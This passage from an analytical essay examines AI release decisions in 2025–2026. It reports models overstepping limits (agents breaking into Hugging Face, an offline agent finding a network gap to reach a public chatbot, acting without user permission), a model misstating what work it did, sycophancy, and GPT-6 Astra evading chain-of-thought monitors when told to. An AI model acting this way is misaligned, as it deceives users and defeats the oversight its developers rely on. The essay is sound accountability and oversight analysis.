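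The testers' unease reached the people who made the decision. OpenAI writes that it had to choose whether to withhold the update based only on subjective impressions, and that it went ahead because the trial users liked the model. It now calls this "the wrong call". The mum effect explains little here, since the testers spoke up, but their warning was vague, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI doesn't name the people who decided or reproduce what they read, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone softened the testers' comments before passing them on.

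A small trial was also a poor way to find this failure. Suppose, hypothetically, that an update seriously harms one user in 5,000. A trial with 10,000 users would include about two such people, and their complaints would hardly change the average rating. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, and at the same rate the update would harm 100,000 of them. Sycophancy is even harder to catch because the people it harms may enjoy it and give the model a good rating.

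In OpenAI's defence, experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and a company that stopped whenever a tester voiced unease would release very little. OpenAI could record these comments to learn how well they predict trouble. If testers had felt uneasy about 10 of the last 50 updates, and 4 of those 10 had caused trouble compared with 1 of the other 40, even a vague comment would be a good reason for another week of testing.

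The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One change used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which software rewards a model for better answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The minister's papers on Ajax had likewise left out the combined risk.

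OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had included too little detail. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. On 29 April, OpenAI published its first explanation, which Willison (2025), a software blogger, criticised as "relatively thin". He welcomed the fuller account published three days later and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

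In that account, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to list known limitations when it released smaller updates. The first promise matters more because it makes testers' warnings a formal part of the launch decision.

### GPT-6 Astra and its less revealing reasoning

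GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a different kind of case because OpenAI disclosed on launch day that the model's "monitorability" was worse than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well other software can detect signs that a model is about to misbehave by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before acting.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI told the public |
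|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and had paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It was pausing some model work over safety concerns |
| 1 September | Astra did meet the critical threshold, but its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Astra was available, and its monitorability had decreased |
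| 22 September | Some health test results had been wrong because of a faulty setup, and some alignment tests had changed |

The August entries come from two Axios articles, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The last entry comes from the change log of Astra's system card, in which OpenAI (2026) dates each correction. Such a log lets readers who relied on the original figures see that they have changed.

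OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states the decline plainly in its own numbered heading. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests with such instructions. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better aligned (more likely to do what people intend) and had added monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

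Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol may depend on how easily each model can be monitored. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose each model misbehaved 100 times, but the monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's cases and 40 percent of Astra's. Astra would have half as many flags without behaving any better. The overview doesn't explain how much the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, so the size of this problem is unknown.

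Another test is more convincing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), researchers planted tempting targets in very hard security tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Such an attempt can be seen in the model's actions, even if its reasoning doesn't reveal it. But the passage doesn't give the number of tests, and no attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Astra may also have recognised the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the limits of testing shortly before release.

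By late September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. Both results could be right if Astra attempts fewer attacks in one setting and more in another, or if it is more capable and so completes more of the attacks it attempts. An approver who had seen only the company's tests would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

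The release comes fairly close to a proper risk acceptance. OpenAI described the weakness, compared Astra with the previous model, explained why it released it anyway and attached conditions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that only a small group of trusted testers would have its strongest cyber capabilities. But the overview, which refers readers to the full system card for more detail, gives no figure for the decline in monitorability, doesn't name who accepted the risk and sets no level of monitorability below which OpenAI would withdraw a model.

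OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, presented chain-of-thought monitoring as one of Astra's protections but didn't mention that the model's reasoning had become less revealing. OpenAI had promised more detail at launch and provided it, so the delay probably did little harm. Still, anyone who read only the earlier post would have trusted the monitoring too much. OpenAI would answer that monitoring is a second layer of protection behind alignment, and that the monitors check actions as well as reasoning.

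### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld and then replaced

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarises the two failures. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times misstating what it had or hadn't done.

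The second failure is a form of misreporting. Someone who gives a model a long task must rely on its account of the work, much as an approver relies on a project manager's. If the model's report lists 200 invoices as checked when it checked only 40, the user may approve payments that nobody has examined.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing "a trade-off". According to Mint, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. That persistence becomes a problem when the model can only finish a job by doing something the user hasn't allowed. It matters that staff reported the results for persistence and for staying within the user's permissions separately, because a summary that averaged them could have rated the model as unchanged.

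*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", but the news reports don't include the scores or define the bar. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this was a narrow failure that a laxer company would have ignored or a bad one that any company would have acted on.

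The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI treated deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch. Yet a decline in monitorability had not stopped GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. One likely reason is that Astra mostly evaded the monitors when researchers told it to, while GPT-6.1's failures could have affected ordinary customers straight away. Another likely reason is that OpenAI already had a flagship model on sale by late September, so it gave up less by withholding an update than it would have by withholding the flagship.

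OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company established stronger safeguards in between. InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters as a result.

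Neither report gives GPT-6.2's results on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed. A customer should ask for those results and for the pass mark used each time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made the tests easier during the delay, the way Queensland Health's project did, but a later release doesn't by itself show that the company fixed the failures.

### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, rated the overall alignment risk "very low", and the September card for Opus 5.5 rated it "low". A customer who reads only the second card will probably find it reassuring and not realize that the rating got worse in about two months. Printing the previous rating beside the new one would prevent this misunderstanding.

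The change could mean that the newer model behaves worse, that it is more capable and so the same behaviour could do more damage, or that Anthropic has become less confident in its tests. The company's public position shifted over the same period. In August, according to Axios, it insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Someone deciding whether to use Opus 5.5 needs to know which explanation is right, because a change in the model's behaviour calls for restrictions on its use, while doubts about the tests call for more testing.

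A worse rating may also reflect franker reporting. If a company's staff have become more willing to rate a risk "low" when they believe it is low, instead of understating it, the published risk will rise even though the actual risk stays the same. Critics who treat every worse rating as a scandal would discourage this honesty, but a developer that wants credit for it should explain what changed.

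### Three reviewers and six days

Outsiders have begun to check developers' accounts of risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and the conditions of METR's review of that incident are better documented than those of its Anthropic reviews.

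Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

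The reviewers had access to the original records, which the Ajax minister never saw, but they had to rely on agents' summaries of them. They disclosed this, which is a strength of the review because readers know to trust its broad findings more than its details. A future team could measure the problem by reading a random sample of the records in full. If the agents had missed serious events in 5 of 100 sampled conversations, the team could roughly estimate how many they had missed elsewhere.

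Mother Jones is also a critic with a conflict of interest. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The magazine's figures for the visits and quotations from the reviewers are easy to check, so the lawsuit matters more for its judgement that the review wasn't "a complete study".

The review concerned an incident that was already public. Reviewing a risk report before a release is harder, because nobody yet knows which of the report's reassurances are wrong. To be useful, the reviewer should publish each point of disagreement with the developer and the evidence both sides used.

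### Safety cases before training continues

The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, before anyone had been asked to approve a release. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught it. OpenAI accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed stronger safeguards at every stage of training. In September it proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue.

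Requiring a safety case during development would move the decision closer to when the danger arises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for a model at the critical level, but a safety case would also require the company to explain why it expects them to work. For a training run, the company might argue that the model has no internet access, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff would then stop it in time.

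An incident on 20 September shows how a safety case can fail. OpenAI was training an agent that was supposed to work offline, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A commitment to quick detection in a safety case would have been met. But an agent that acts once every ten seconds could take 900 actions in two and a half hours, so the case also needed a commitment to stop the run quickly, and somebody needed to test that commitment with a drill.

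OpenAI had already tried something similar without the formal document. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused certain training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. The chatbot incident happened 23 days after the restart. Mint doesn't identify the run involved, so it may have been a different one. Either way, the company had just reviewed its training security and still missed a way out. That is a reason to have outsiders challenge the assumptions in a safety case before anyone accepts it.

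The effect on candour is harder to predict. A halted training run can resume after a repair, unlike a cancelled project in Levitt and Snyder's model, so an engineer has less to lose by speaking up. But the company loses expensive computing time each day of the halt, so its managers will want a safety case that lets the run continue. If the same team trains the model, writes the safety case and judges it, the case may become a formality.

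The better versions of the proposal would name a person outside the training team who can stop the run, and list in advance the observations that would invalidate the case. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, a restriction engineers can check every day.

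### Evaluators inside the companies

Safety cases need readers who don't work for the developer. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators control what they publish, disclose the terms of their access, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

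The arrangements that followed differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments | "Employee-like" access; METR publishes the results |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Embedded evaluation, led by its AI business Faculty | Anthropic pays; the two companies also run a joint business group |
| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
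| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses the staff they may speak to |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' behaviour during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

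OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length of their visits. Transluce's task is closest to what OpenAI lacked in April 2025, when someone looking for gaps in the tests might have noticed that none covered sycophancy.

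Accenture's appointment is hard to reconcile with the open letter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic began in December 2025 and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Because Accenture has a client to keep, its favourable findings will be less persuasive than METR's, though it may still do careful work and, as a large firm, can supply staff that a small nonprofit doesn't have.

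At OpenAI, critics object most to the limits on conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the Apollo team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with any employee who approaches them without having been approved by OpenAI in advance. An engineer who fears punishment may therefore say nothing, because OpenAI would learn of the conversation before it took place. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

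A dispute in October may have increased such fears. OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't settle who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff have to guess which conversations are safe. A written list of what they may tell an assessor without permission would help them more than a general statement of support.

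OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI has some legitimate reasons to limit access, since unrestricted access to an advanced model's code would create a security risk. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the scheme plausibly meets the White House accord, but finds that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

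Apollo did obtain one valuable right, to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. If an evaluator finds no problems in 10 areas but has no access to another 5, readers need to know about those 5. Otherwise, they would probably assume that all 15 were sound.

None of the published terms described here lets an evaluator stop a release or a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This would work well with safety cases, which consist of such claims. The developer could also promise to publish a reply to each disproved claim before going ahead, which would leave the decision with its managers but make it harder for them to ignore a warning.

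### Decisions that leave no public trace

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI wrote the account of its mistake with GPT-4o and chose which results to include in the overview of GPT-6 Astra. Self-criticism is more credible than self-praise because a company gains less by inventing it, but a company can still leave the most embarrassing details out of a frank account. The status reports that managers read before these launches remain unpublished, so outsiders can compare the public statements with later events but can't measure how much each layer of management left out.

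The decisions that become public are also unrepresentative. Suppose a company finds serious failures in ten models, releases four and withholds six. If it discloses the failures of all four released models and the press learns of only one withheld model, outsiders will think the company releases 80 percent of its flawed models, when the true figure is 40 percent.

Outsiders can also underestimate how often a company releases models with known failures, because withholding a model makes the company look careful, which gives it a reason to announce the decision. If a company finds failures in ten models, releases seven, admits the failures of only two of those, and announces all three that it withheld, outsiders will put the release rate at 40 percent when it is really 70. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report, on which OpenAI's safety chief commented the same day. Nobody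 outside the company knows how many other models it has quietly dropped or approved.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro quotes his claim that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These are allegations, and OpenAI may be able to rebut them. Through the lawsuit, California may obtain internal reports that show when staff and senior managers first knew of each incident, as the claimants in the Horizon case obtained the error log.
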